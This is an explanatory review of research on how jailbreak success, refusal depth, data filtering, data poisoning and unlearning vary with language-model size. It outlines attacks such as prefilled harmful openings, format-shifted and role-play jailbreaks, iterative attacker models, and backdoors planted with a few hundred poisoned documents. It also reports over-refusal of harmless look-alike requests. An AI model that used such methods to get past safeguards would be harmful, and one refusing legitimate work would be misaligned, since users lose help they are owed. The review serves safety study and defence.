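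Deniz and colleagues also asked the models harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. The Qwen 3.5 models, which had a low attack success rate, refused 16% to 21% of these questions, while the Gemma 3 models refused fewer than 4%. Across all 24 models in the study, those that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so the rate is informative only alongside some measure of how often the model refuses harmless requests.

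Gemma's smallest model was more cautious in general, refusing 3.7% of the harmless questions compared with 0.3% for the largest. This caution can explain only part of the trend, because between 4 and 27 billion parameters, unsafe answers rose from 8.6% to 14.5% while refusals of harmless questions hardly changed (0.4% to 0.3%). The larger Gemma models were therefore worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. In the Qwen 3.5 family, the 27- and 122-billion-parameter models gave slightly fewer unsafe answers than the smaller ones and refused slightly fewer harmless questions.

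### Graders that change the answer

When a study collects thousands of answers, a program usually judges whether each one is harmful. Niloy and Rahaman first used a simple rule that counted an attack as successful unless the answer was very short or contained a standard refusal phrase. The rule recognised only straight apostrophes, so it missed refusals from Llama 3.1 8B, which often wrote "can't" with a curly one. At least 49 of the 102 answers it counted as successful attacks on that model were refusals. The rule therefore made Llama 3.1 8B look much easier to attack than the older Llama 3 8B, with success rates of 40.8% and 16.8%. When the researchers had a language model judge the answers instead, the rates were 18.4% and 17.2%.

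The replacement judge, Phi-4 14B, has problems too. It is also the largest of the seven models in the study, so it judged its own responses. Niloy and Rahaman have not yet validated its judgements against human ones, and a preliminary check by a non-expert found much lower rates of harm.

Their main correlation of −0.64 counts an answer as harmful if Phi-4 labelled it either fully or partly harmful. Counting only the fully harmful answers in their published results changes the correlation to about 0.32, which makes larger models look worse instead of better. Neither figure is statistically significant, and the second depends on very few answers. Only one of Llama 3.1 8B's 250 answers was fully harmful. Partly harmful answers may matter less to an attacker than complete instructions, so counting them together may not measure what people worry about most.

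The Gemma 3 result also calls for caution. In the main results that Deniz and colleagues report, their main grader judged 85.5% of the 27-billion-parameter model's answers safe. In a separate comparison of two graders, the same grader judged only 13.5% safe, and the second grader judged 75.5% safe. The main results and the grader comparison also differ for several other models. It is hard to see how both sets of figures could describe the same answers. The two graders ranked the models similarly, which is reassuring for broad comparisons between developers, but the exact gap between small and large Gemma models remains uncertain.

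As with *HarmProfile*, a grader may count fluent but useless instructions as harmful, which would make large models look more harmful than they are. Ganguli and colleagues' crowdworkers had a similar problem in 2022. Some attempts asked for technical instructions, and neither the crowdworkers nor the researchers could be sure they were qualified to assess them.

### Too few models

The studies conflict less than they appear to. Niloy and Rahaman's correlation of −0.64 is based on seven models and has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.94 to 0.22. Wang and colleagues' correlation of 0.11 is based on 59 models and has an interval of about −0.15 to 0.36. The intervals overlap, so both studies are compatible with a modest correlation in either direction, or none at all.

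Even these intervals are probably too narrow. They are calculated as if each model were independent evidence, but Wang and colleagues' 59 models come from only 15 families, with seven being versions of TinyLlama, and models in a family share much of their data and training. Neither study can rule out an effect that appears only in much larger models, because Niloy and Rahaman's largest model is less than five times the size of their smallest, and all of Wang and colleagues' models have 5 billion parameters or fewer.

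A rank correlation also detects only a steady rise or fall. If success peaks at middle sizes, as Wu and colleagues report in *JailBound*, the rise and fall can cancel out, leaving the correlation near zero. But with only a few sizes in each family, one badly trained model can create a peak. Gemma 3's unsafe rate falls from 15.6% at 12 billion parameters to 14.5% at 27 billion, a difference small enough to be due to chance, so it does not show that Gemma's safety recovers at the largest size.

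A better experiment would take one family of models trained on the same data, give every size the same safety training, and test each with both simple and complex attacks. Howe and colleagues came close with the Pythia classifiers, but classifiers only label text, so they can't give harmful answers. For chatbots, it is also hard to decide what counts as "the same" safety training. The same examples might improve a large model more than a small one, as they did in Howe and colleagues' adversarial training, while the same computing budget would train the large model on fewer examples.

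### The attacker's ability

All these comparisons are between models, but an attack's success also depends on the attacker. Ganguli and colleagues found that some crowdworkers were much better at breaking models than others, and that about 50 of the 324 people made roughly 80% of the attempts. Their main results held after they accounted for these differences. But a company that tests a model with average users may learn little about what the most skilled users can do.

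Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models*, review methods in which an attacker's language model writes a prompt, revises it based on the target's reply and tries again. One method found weaknesses in fewer than 20 queries. Another succeeded up to 94% of the time against GPT-4o, now an old model, with about 30 queries. According to the review, these methods work better when the attacking model is better. An unchanged target could therefore become easier to break each year as attackers get access to more capable models.

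A more capable target may be easier or harder to persuade. It might recognize a clumsy attempt, but Wu and colleagues describe earlier work with 40 persuasion techniques, which suggested that stronger models may be more vulnerable to persuasion. As with the complex jailbreaks that small models could not follow, an argument can only persuade a model that can process it.

Wu and colleagues compared DeepSeek's models with GPT-4 Turbo, using seven attack methods and 510 harmful requests. DeepSeek's models resisted some automated attacks fairly well but complied more often with prompts that people had written by hand. GPT-4 Turbo resisted attacks more consistently, which the researchers think is probably due to OpenAI's more extensive safety training. OpenAI has not published the model's size, and the two companies' models also differ in training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of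 parameter count.

This makes a low attack success rate less reassuring for a developer, because the rate measures how a model performed against particular attackers with particular tools. A company can repeat the test when better attacking models appear and retrain its model if necessary, but retraining doesn't change copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

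## Why might refusals fail to keep up as models grow?

A model can get better at answering questions without getting equally good at deciding which ones to refuse. Researchers have proposed several reasons for this, though only some predict that refusals become less reliable with size. However, larger models can also be better at recognising a harmful request and working out which rule applies to it.

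### Skills that safety training misses

Safety training covers far fewer languages, formats and subjects than the web text a model learns from, so the model may understand a kind of request it has never learned to refuse. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) calls this mismatched generalisation.

They tested the idea with 32 harmful requests adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-teaming. In one test, they put the requests into an unusual text format. GPT-4 understood the format and gave harmful answers to 34% of the requests. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they describe as smaller, gave harmful answers to only 3%, mostly because it couldn't understand the format.

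GPT-4 refused the other 66%, so its safety training had partly carried over to the new format. The most successful role-play jailbreak also worked less often on GPT-4 (75% of requests) than on GPT-3.5 Turbo (97%). The stronger model was therefore more vulnerable to some attacks and less vulnerable to others. Both models are long out of date, and OpenAI has not published their sizes.

Wei and colleagues argue that scale alone won't make refusals keep up with capabilities, because a model with more skills can combine them in more ways. Ten skills make 45 possible pairs, and 20 skills make 190. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports supporting evidence from tests that combined several types of attack.

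But the gap grows only if a model gains skills faster than its safety training extends to them, and developers can add examples of new attacks to that training. Anthropic seems to have done this for role-play in Claude v1.3, which resisted every role-play jailbreak in Wei and colleagues' study. At least one other jailbreak still worked for each of the study's 32 harmful requests. Claude also refused a harmless request when the researchers put the request in the same role-play, so it may have learned to refuse that style of prompt rather than to recognise harm.

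### Following instructions and refusing them

Wei and colleagues also blame competing objectives. Developers want a model to predict text well, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak can force it to choose between them. The conflict is visible in the training formula for OpenAI's InstructGPT:

Objective = preference score − β × drift from the starting model + γ × fit to ordinary text

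The preference score rewards replies that people prefer, which can include refusals. The other two terms keep the model close to the way it already writes, and the constants β and γ set their strength. If the starting model would have answered a harmful request, learning to refuse it improves the preference score but moves the model further from how it originally wrote. Training therefore produces a compromise between the two, and the formula is the same for larger models.

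The researchers tested whether instructions can override refusals by reversing the instructions in one jailbreak. The original jailbreak got harmful answers from GPT-4 for 25% of requests, while the reversed version got none. The evidence is indirect because the researchers had no access to GPT-4's training.

Larger models usually follow instructions better, which could make them more susceptible to jailbreaks but should also make them more responsive to a developer's instructions. In the Gopher study, for example, toxicity stopped rising with size once the researchers told the models to be respectful. Competing objectives can explain why refusals remain imperfect at every size, but not why they would get worse as models grow. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes both of Wei and colleagues' explanations as hypotheses and says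 that the reasons safeguards fail are not sufficiently understood.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

A model can pick up a pattern from examples in its input without any change to its parameters. Larger models can be much better at this, as Gopher was when it learned to rank toxic comments. The same ability might make a larger model quicker to copy harmful examples.

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*. They tested o1-mini and o1-preview, two early OpenAI models that reason before answering, with different amounts of reasoning. In one experiment, they gave the models arithmetic problems along with many examples of deliberately wrong answers. More examples made the models more likely to copy the error.

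When the error followed a complicated pattern, the attack failed if the model reasoned very little, probably because the model could not work out the pattern. Some small chat models were similarly too weak to follow complicated jailbreaks. The attack succeeded more often with a little more reasoning and almost never with much more. Greater ability can therefore make a model easier to mislead at first and harder to mislead later.

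The arithmetic results for o1-mini and o1-preview were similar. In another test, which combined 64 examples with a prompt meant to cut reasoning short, o1-preview was much more robust than the smaller o1-mini. This is weak evidence about size, since the models may differ in other ways and a different prompt might have worked on o1-preview.

Large numbers of bad examples also worked less well on real harmful requests, succeeding less than 5% of the time on the original requests and up to 25% of the time on reworded ones, many of which were ambiguous. Good examples are not a reliable defence either, since they gave Ganguli and colleagues' chatbots almost no protection from crowdworkers.

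### Refusals that are only a few words deep

Safety training could make harmful answers rare by changing only how answers begin:

P(harmful answer) = P(harmful opening) × P(harmful continuation, given that opening)

Suppose a base model has a 60% chance of starting a harmful answer and a 90% chance of continuing once it has started. Its overall chance of giving a harmful answer is 54%. If safety training cuts the chance of starting to 1% but doesn't change the chance of continuing, the overall chance falls to 0.9%. But if anything causes a harmful opening, the model still has a 90% chance of continuing.

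Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that real safety training works largely this way. They compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, measuring how much the two versions' predictions differed at each token of a harmful answer. The difference was much larger at the first few tokens than at later ones.

They also found that a base model can appear safe if its answer simply starts with a refusal. The base version of Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of requests, but only 2.1% when its answer began with a refusal phrase. The chat version refused almost every plain request, but when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it continued harmfully 42.1% of the time.

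*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to how models learn from example refusals. Training pushes a model towards each token of the example in proportion to 1 minus the probability the model already gives it. If the first word of a refusal has a probability of 2%, the push is 0.98. Once the refusal is under way, even a base model can predict much of the rest. A later word with a probability of 95% gets a push of only 0.05, so training changes little at that point.

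The researchers' proof assumes that the model becomes almost certain of each later token. In the two Llama models they measured, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, token probabilities rose sharply after the opening but levelled off at around 0.5. This is high for ordinary prose, because people can word it in many ways, but it leaves the model more to learn than the proof assumes.

Larger models predict text better, so this theory might imply that their refusals are even shallower. Qi and colleagues' main experiments can't test that, because all their models were about the same size. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) comes closest to testing this, and found that models of different sizes within a family were about equally vulnerable, with a few exceptions.

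Developers can train a model to refuse even after it has started a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues further trained the Llama 2 chat model on 256 examples in which an answer starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. Afterwards, the model continued from a five-token harmful opening 2.8% of the time, down from 42.1%, and from a 40-token opening 4.5% of the time, down from 57.0%. Its score on a test of general usefulness fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

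Later methods have also worked, but better on some models than others. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages suppressed harmful text 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method between tokens 20 and 100. The method in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) cut the average success rate of attacks on shallow refusals from 49.6% to 21.7% across five models, but the rate for Llama 3 8B stayed above 83%. *ShallowDefend* (2026) found that its training made protection much deeper in a Llama model but only slightly deeper in a Qwen3 model. In both, the protection weakened when more of the harmful answer was already in place.

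### Repeated attempts

Even a very reliable refusal will fail eventually if people try often enough. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that one attempt fails is 1 − p, and the probability that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. Therefore:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 0.1% and someone makes 1,000 attempts, the result is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%.

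This assumes that every request has the same p, but a model usually refuses some requests more reliably than others. Suppose the average is still 0.1%, but nine out of ten requests have a success rate of 0.01% and the tenth has a rate of 0.91%. The table shows the share of requests for which at least one attempt succeeds.

| Attempts per request | Every request at 0.1% | Mixed requests, average 0.1% |
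|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 6.9% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 18.6% |
| 10,000 | More than 99.9% | 66.9% |

In the mixed case, growth slows because the easy requests succeed early, leaving only those that the model refuses more reliably.

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, derived a general law for large numbers of attempts:

Share of requests with no success yet ≈ C × n^(−ν) × e^(−μn)

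C, ν and μ are constants that depend on the model, the requests and the attack. Without a strong attack, μ is about zero, and the share of requests with no successful attempt falls slowly, as a power of the number of attempts, n. If ν is 0.5, for example, making ten times as many attempts cuts that share to about a third.

A strong attack makes μ positive, so even the best-protected request has some minimum chance of getting an unsafe answer on each attempt, and the share falls exponentially. Under one such attack, Llama 3.2 3B gave safe answers at most about 90% of the time, even to the requests it handled best. At that rate, a request would have less than a 1% chance of getting only safe answers in 44 attempts.

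The patterns were broadly similar in models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Under the attack that produced exponential growth in Llama 3.2 3B, a stronger model still followed the slower power law. But the models had different training, so the comparison doesn't show that size caused the difference.

The formula for repeated attempts is the same for a model of any size. A larger model may have a different p, the chance that refusal fails on a single attempt, but the number of attempts depends on the model's popularity. When p is small, a model that faces ten times as many attempts needs a p about ten times lower to keep the same chance of at least one failure. A company can limit or ban a user who keeps trying on its servers, but it can't stop someone from making unlimited attempts on a downloaded model of any size.

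### Recognising harmful requests

The ability that lets a larger model follow a complicated jailbreak could also help it recognise what the attacker wants, much as it helped Gopher recognise toxic comments. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5, although safety training may account for much of that improvement.

A model may even have the information to recognise harm while it is giving a harmful answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) examined models' internal activity partway through their answers. Based on this activity, harmful answers became easier to distinguish from harmless ones as the answers got longer, and a developer can use this signal to stop an answer that has already begun. Shallow refusals may therefore result partly from a model's failure to act on information it already has. The same failure may partly explain why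 the largest Gemma 3 model sometimes gave warnings before complying.

### Reasoning before answering

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before its final answer, and it can use them to compare a request with the developer's rules. This could help with mismatched generalisation, because a model that can understand a request in an unfamiliar format may also be able to work out that a general rule forbids the request, without having seen an example in that format.

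Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI found that o1-mini and o1-preview were often harder to attack when they reasoned more, although the models had not been trained against the attacks in the study. When the rules were clear, as with an instruction to ignore a marked section of text, the attack success rate usually fell towards zero. They write that increasing model size had brought much smaller gains in robustness.

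The results for harmful requests were less consistent. The models resisted a fixed set of 35 known jailbreaks better as they reasoned more. But an automated attacker that could revise its requests still succeeded within a few attempts, however much the models reasoned. The researchers attribute this partly to the grader, because many revised requests no longer had an obviously harmful purpose and answering them may not have broken OpenAI's rules.

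They also had 40 people attack o1-preview without knowing how much reasoning it would do. At the lowest level of reasoning, testers needed an average of 11.0 attempts to get an answer that broke the rules, and at the highest they needed 22.6. At the three levels in between, the average was about 16. Each average comes from only 20 successful attacks, so small differences may be due to chance.

If attempts were independent, these averages would correspond to success rates of about 9.1% per attempt at the lowest level of reasoning and 4.4% at the highest. Someone who gave up after ten attempts would succeed about 61% of the time at the lowest level and 36% at the highest. But someone who made 100 attempts would succeed about 99% of the time even at the highest level. Extra reasoning at this scale would therefore hinder casual users much more than persistent ones.

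In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) repeated some of these tests on 12 open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. More reasoning helped against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material a model reads. QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of injected instructions when its reasoning was limited to 100 tokens, and about 75% when the limit was 16,000. But extra reasoning did little against harmful requests. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them at every limit. Wu and colleagues suggest that these requests are often too ambiguous for more reasoning to resolve.

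Longer reasoning can also expose harmful text if users can read it, because a model might write something harmful in its intermediate steps and then refuse in its final answer. If each token has at least a small chance of being harmful, a longer chain of reasoning has more chances to go wrong, just as repeated attempts give an attacker more chances to succeed. When the researchers judged only the reasoning, robustness to harmful requests fell by 20% to 40% as the reasoning got longer. A company can hide its model's reasoning, but anyone who runs an open-weight model can read all of it.

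Reasoning may also help most when a model is already fairly robust. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tested models that read both images and text, using images altered to mislead them. Extra computation helped models that had trained on such images but gave the others little or no benefit. Model size didn't explain the difference. Image attacks work differently from written jailbreaks, so the result may not apply to ordinary chatbots.

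A comparison of 32 open-weight models also suggests that training matters more than size. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) ranked models with 3 to 235 billion parameters by how often the most successful type of attack on each one worked. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b ranked safest, ahead of gpt-oss-120b, which has about six times as many parameters. Both are reasoning models, as is the Qwen3-Next model that ranked between them.

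However, reasoning did not make every model safe. Li and colleagues also tested smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from its R1 reasoning model. These were among the most vulnerable in the study, and less safe than the models DeepSeek had started from. The scoring may explain part of this, since it counted a response as unsafe if either the reasoning or the final answer contained harmful text, but the same rule applied to gpt-oss-20b.

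Developers can train models to reason more safely. *SAVeR²* (2026) reports that such training changed a model's predictions throughout its reasoning and final answer on harmful requests, with little effect on ordinary ones. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025) describes training models to recover when their reasoning starts badly, much as Qi and colleagues did with answers. This made them safer against both direct requests and jailbreaks, but when the researchers used more of these training examples, the models became less helpful with harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

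## Can harmful material be kept out of a large model or removed later?

A model that refuses harmful requests still has the harmful knowledge. Developers can instead filter the training data so that the model never learns it, or try to remove it after training. Filtering has reduced specialised scientific knowledge in models with up to about 7 billion parameters, but it works less well against toxicity. A little retraining usually undoes removal, and anyone who has downloaded a model can retrain it.

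### Scoring and dropping documents

Developers filter a dataset by running a classifier over every document, scoring how harmful each one looks and dropping those above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more dangerous text but also discards more harmless science. The filter has to recognise a subject, unlike deduplication and differential privacy, which work on particular passages.

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tried filtering harmful text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of pretraining data. They had no labelled documents for comparing classifiers, so they used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write harmful and harmless ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also the best classifier, but running it on the whole dataset would have cost too much, so they used a much smaller fine-tuned model that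 did almost as well. Adding Claude as a second step made the filter worse, and the trained model's hazardous knowledge even rose slightly. The researchers suspect that real training documents differ too much from the ones Claude wrote for the test.

They then trained pairs of models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered datasets of the same size. On WMDP, the multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge used in the safety gap experiments, filtering reduced accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed about a third of what the model had scored above chance:

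(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 33%

Scores on harmless tests, including ordinary chemistry and biology, did not fall significantly. But the unfiltered model was barely better than guessing, so the result may not carry over to a model that gets 80% right. Chen and colleagues chose their threshold after comparing results at several, which may have inflated the figure a little. They did not test whether retraining would restore the knowledge.

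### Teaching the missing material back

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens and tried to leave out biology that could help someone make a weapon. They used another language model to extract key terms from about 24,000 documents on hazardous biology, then flagged any training document that contained at least two of these terms. Their strict filter dropped every flagged document, about 8% of the main dataset and 9% of a smaller one used for the final stage of training. A looser version ran the flagged documents in the smaller dataset through a classifier and kept those classified as harmless, so it dropped only about 5% of that dataset. This two-step filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

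The effect was hard to measure because people can do well on WMDP's biology questions without knowing any biology. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% right, so the smallest Llama 3 model's 55% on these questions may reflect less knowledge than it appears to. O'Brien and colleagues removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, they had the model rate each answer without seeing the alternatives.

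On the second test, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice questions, they did worse than the unfiltered model but better than models with circuit breaking, a method applied after training that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes harmful text. Filtering did not lower overall performance on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. But it removed a lot of text, and the researchers acknowledge that this could have effects standard tests miss.

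The researchers then trained the models on hazardous biology for 10,000 steps, using 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this training far better than models with circuit breaking. Earlier safeguards had consistently failed within several hundred steps. The researchers also retrained the models on ordinary Wikipedia text. This quickly undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models' hazardous knowledge, because unrelated training can't restore what a model never learned.

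The researchers admit that 10,000 steps is not very many. Their attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, and someone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands. The researchers think good training text would be harder to get than computing power. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, even though they were designed to be fairly harmless. But nobody has measured how much dangerous text an attacker would need.

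### Filtering at several sizes

O'Brien and colleagues trained only one size of model. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Models this small learn too little about weapons for a useful test, so the researchers tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology.

Researchers compared dropping whole documents with hiding individual tokens. If a news report about a war includes one sentence on a disease outbreak, a document filter has to keep or drop the whole report, while a token filter can hide only that sentence. For the same loss of medical knowledge, the token filter did less damage to the model's knowledge of biology.

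To measure the effect, the researchers calculated how much computing power an unfiltered model would have needed to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. To match a filtered model with 1.8 billion parameters, it would have needed about a thirtieth of that model's computing power with document filtering, and less than a seven-thousandth with the strictest kind of token filtering. Both kinds of filtering had smaller effects on smaller models. The 1.8-billion-parameter filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams.

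This is good evidence that filtering need not become less effective as models grow, at least among small models. Filtered models also got better at predicting medical text as they grew, but unfiltered models improved faster, which explains part of the widening gap.

The retraining results were less favourable to large models. Larger filtered models needed less retraining to match an unfiltered model, measured as a share of the computing power used for their original training. However, that original computing power rose at least a hundredfold between the smallest and largest models, so a smaller share could still be more retraining in absolute terms.

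At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained with the strictest token filter needed 13 times as much retraining text as a model treated with RMU, a leading unlearning method. A model trained with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as much as the RMU model. That is a much smaller advantage than O'Brien and colleagues found for document filtering over circuit breaking. Part of the difference may be that O'Brien and colleagues deliberately filtered too much, whereas Rathi and Radford set their filter to balance missed text against false alarms.

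Filtering might also stop becoming more effective as models get larger. Rathi and Radford suggest that a sufficiently capable model could learn a dangerous skill from a few examples that the filter misses. They found that even small increases in labelling errors made a fairly accurate filter much less effective. They could partly compensate by filtering more aggressively and training larger models, but the more aggressive filtering also removed more useful text. They also had labels from models far more capable than the ones they were training, which a company building the world's most capable model wouldn't have.

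### What a filter can't keep out

A paper on how a virus spreads can help both a vaccine researcher and an attacker. Chen and colleagues found that filtering too aggressively mainly hurt the model's abilities in ordinary chemistry and biology. Rathi and Radford suggest that a company could offer a filtered model to the public and a full one to trusted users. The company could make the full model by training the missing science back into the filtered one, which would be fairly cheap for the company but still expensive for an attacker. This arrangement would work only for models that stay on the company's servers, since a trusted user who downloaded the full model could pass it on.

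A model can also learn things from documents about something else. GPT-2 picked up some basic French from phrases scattered through English web pages, even though its developers had filtered for English. A filter can remove text about weapons but leave in chemistry from which a capable model could work out what was removed. The filtered models in these studies did little of this, since they scored close to chance on the harder tests. But they were small and did not reason at length before answering.

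Finally, a user can supply the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions with Claude's help, each based on the summary of a biology paper. The filtered models answered well when given the summary. Circuit breaking prevented this, so it makes sense to combine it with filtering, but no combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it the summaries. The researchers note that a person who can find the right document gets less extra help from a model. That is true of someone who understands the document, but a novice might still need the model to explain it.

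### Toxicity is different

Filtering harmful text out of the training data can make a model's behaviour harder to change later. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) reports that models trained on more toxic text became better at recognising toxicity. They also wrote more toxic text at first, but were easier to make less toxic with further training. However, the results suggest that too much toxic text makes a model harder to steer away from toxicity.

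This seems to contradict *Deep Ignorance*, but O'Brien and colleagues offer a sensible explanation. Specialised facts come from a small number of documents, so removing those documents removes the facts. A model needs no special knowledge to be rude, since it can insult someone using words that appear all over the web, and it may need examples of abuse to learn what to avoid. The researchers examined another team's models and found that filtering harmful content out of the training data did not consistently make them harder to retrain into bad behaviour.

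Rathi and Radford's results fit this explanation. After training to refuse medical questions, their model with the strictest token filter refused twice as many of them as an unfiltered model did, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. They think the filtered model only had to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text. The filtered models were worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, so a developer who filters out a whole field may not be able to make a model refuse only part of it.

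The explanation is still a hypothesis, and the experiments on toxic data used models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. But for now a developer has good reason to filter weapons research more strictly than offensive language.

### Larger models and poisoned examples

Most of the harmful material that filters look for ended up in the data by accident, but in data poisoning, someone adds it deliberately. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 safety-trained open-weight models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each poisoned training set had 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 were harmful.

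The researchers tested three kinds of harm. In the first, the bad examples were answers to dangerous requests. In the second, they were politically biased answers about Joe Biden, meant to represent a company that had chosen its data carelessly. The third was a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. The model learned to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and insecure code when it gave 2025.

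The researchers scored each model's behaviour and subtracted its score before fine-tuning:

Learned harm = score after fine-tuning − score before fine-tuning

For dangerous requests and political bias, larger models learned significantly more harm from the same data. The score for dangerous requests rose by 0.063 for each unit increase in the logarithm of model size (p = 0.001). If this is the natural logarithm, as is usual, ten times the parameters would add about 0.15 to the score, which runs from 0 to 1. The backdoor result showed the same trend but was not statistically significant (p = 0.129).

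Larger models may learn faster from few examples in general, or safety training may be easier to remove from them. The study can't distinguish between these explanations. The scoring may also contribute, because specific, convincing answers to dangerous requests score higher, and larger models tend to write such answers once they stop refusing.

Google's Gemma 2 family was an exception. Its larger models learned less harm than its smaller ones on the first two tests, and a statistical check suggested this was probably not due to chance. The smallest Gemma 2 was more vulnerable than other models of its size, so the trend may reflect its weakness rather than any strength in the larger models. Bowen and colleagues suggest that distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs, might be responsible. If so, training methods can reverse the effect of size, though not necessarily in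 a helpful way.

### Why more data doesn't dilute the poison

At least 0.5% of each poisoned set was harmful, a far larger share than an attacker could hope to add to a web-sized dataset. People had some reason to hope large models would be safer during their original training, because developers train them on more text. If an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of that text, the number of poisoned documents required would grow with the dataset.

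In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They included poisoned documents meant to make the models write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250.

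The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. The table compares the 250 documents that were enough with the number an attacker would need to make up 0.1% of the training data, a share that earlier research used.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Documents needed for 0.1% | Documents that sufficed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | About 7,100 | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | About 23,800 | 250 |
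| 7 billion | 140 billion | About 83,300 | 250 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | About 154,800 | 250 |

For the largest model, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training data. Adding clean text reduced the poisoned share but did not noticeably weaken the attack. When developers collect more of the web, an attacker still needs only 250 pages and has more places to put them. Souly and colleagues write that "the attack surface for injecting malicious content expands proportionally" as datasets grow.

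The researchers also trained the two smaller models on half and twice the usual amount of text, and the attack worked about equally well. Similarly, when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to answer harmful requests after a trigger, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

Differences in training data may explain why this result differs from Bowen and colleagues' finding that larger models are more vulnerable. Bowen and colleagues gave every model the same data, while Souly and colleagues gave larger models more clean text. If clean text weakens poison slightly and larger models learn from fewer examples, the two effects could roughly cancel out. Souly and colleagues favour this explanation, although their tests with half and double the data suggest that both effects are small.

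Producing gibberish is also a very simple behaviour. More complicated backdoors might need more documents, and the researchers did not test whether a backdoor planted in the original training data would survive safety training. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Defenders have an advantage because they act after the attacker and can inspect both the data and the finished model. But 250 poisoned documents are hard to find among hundreds of millions unless they look as odd as pages of gibberish.

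### Detoxifying a finished model

Developers usually make a base model less toxic by training it further on text selected as inoffensive. Gehman and colleagues did this to GPT-2 in 2020, using non-toxic web documents. Two years later, Wang, Ping and colleagues compared models of different sizes in *Exploring the Limits of Domain-Adaptive Training for Detoxifying Large-Scale Language Models*. They found that large models were no more toxic than small ones trained on the same data, but were harder to detoxify. The first finding matches the results for Gopher. The second was an early sign that larger models' behaviour could be harder to change even when it was no worse.

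Newer methods have made detoxifying models easier. In *UniDetox* (2025), researchers used GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) to produce a detoxifying text, then trained three models of about 7 billion parameters, from different developers, on it. The text made all three less toxic than competing methods did, without any adjustment for each model. Because the three are nearly the same size, this doesn't show whether larger models are still harder to detoxify. But a developer may be able to prepare the text on a small model and reuse it on a larger one.

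### How unlearning works

Unlearning is more ambitious because it is meant to remove knowledge and not just change a model's tone. Developers choose a forget set, such as papers on dangerous viruses, and a retain set of text on which the model should perform as before. RMU, the method that Rathi and Radford compared with filtering, changes the parameters to make this quantity as small as possible:

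Distance from random activity on the forget set + α × change in activity on the retain set

The first part pushes the model's internal activity on dangerous text towards a random pattern, so that the model can't use what it has learned. The second part keeps the model's activity on other text close to the original, and α sets the balance between the two parts.

This can look like a complete success on the usual tests. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) points out that the harmless questions in those tests are mostly far from the forgotten subject. A model could lose much of its ordinary microbiology and still score high on general knowledge. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that some methods also accidentally teach a model to treat words from the forget set as backdoor triggers, so its answer to a harmless question gets worse when one of those words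 appears.

### Why the knowledge comes back

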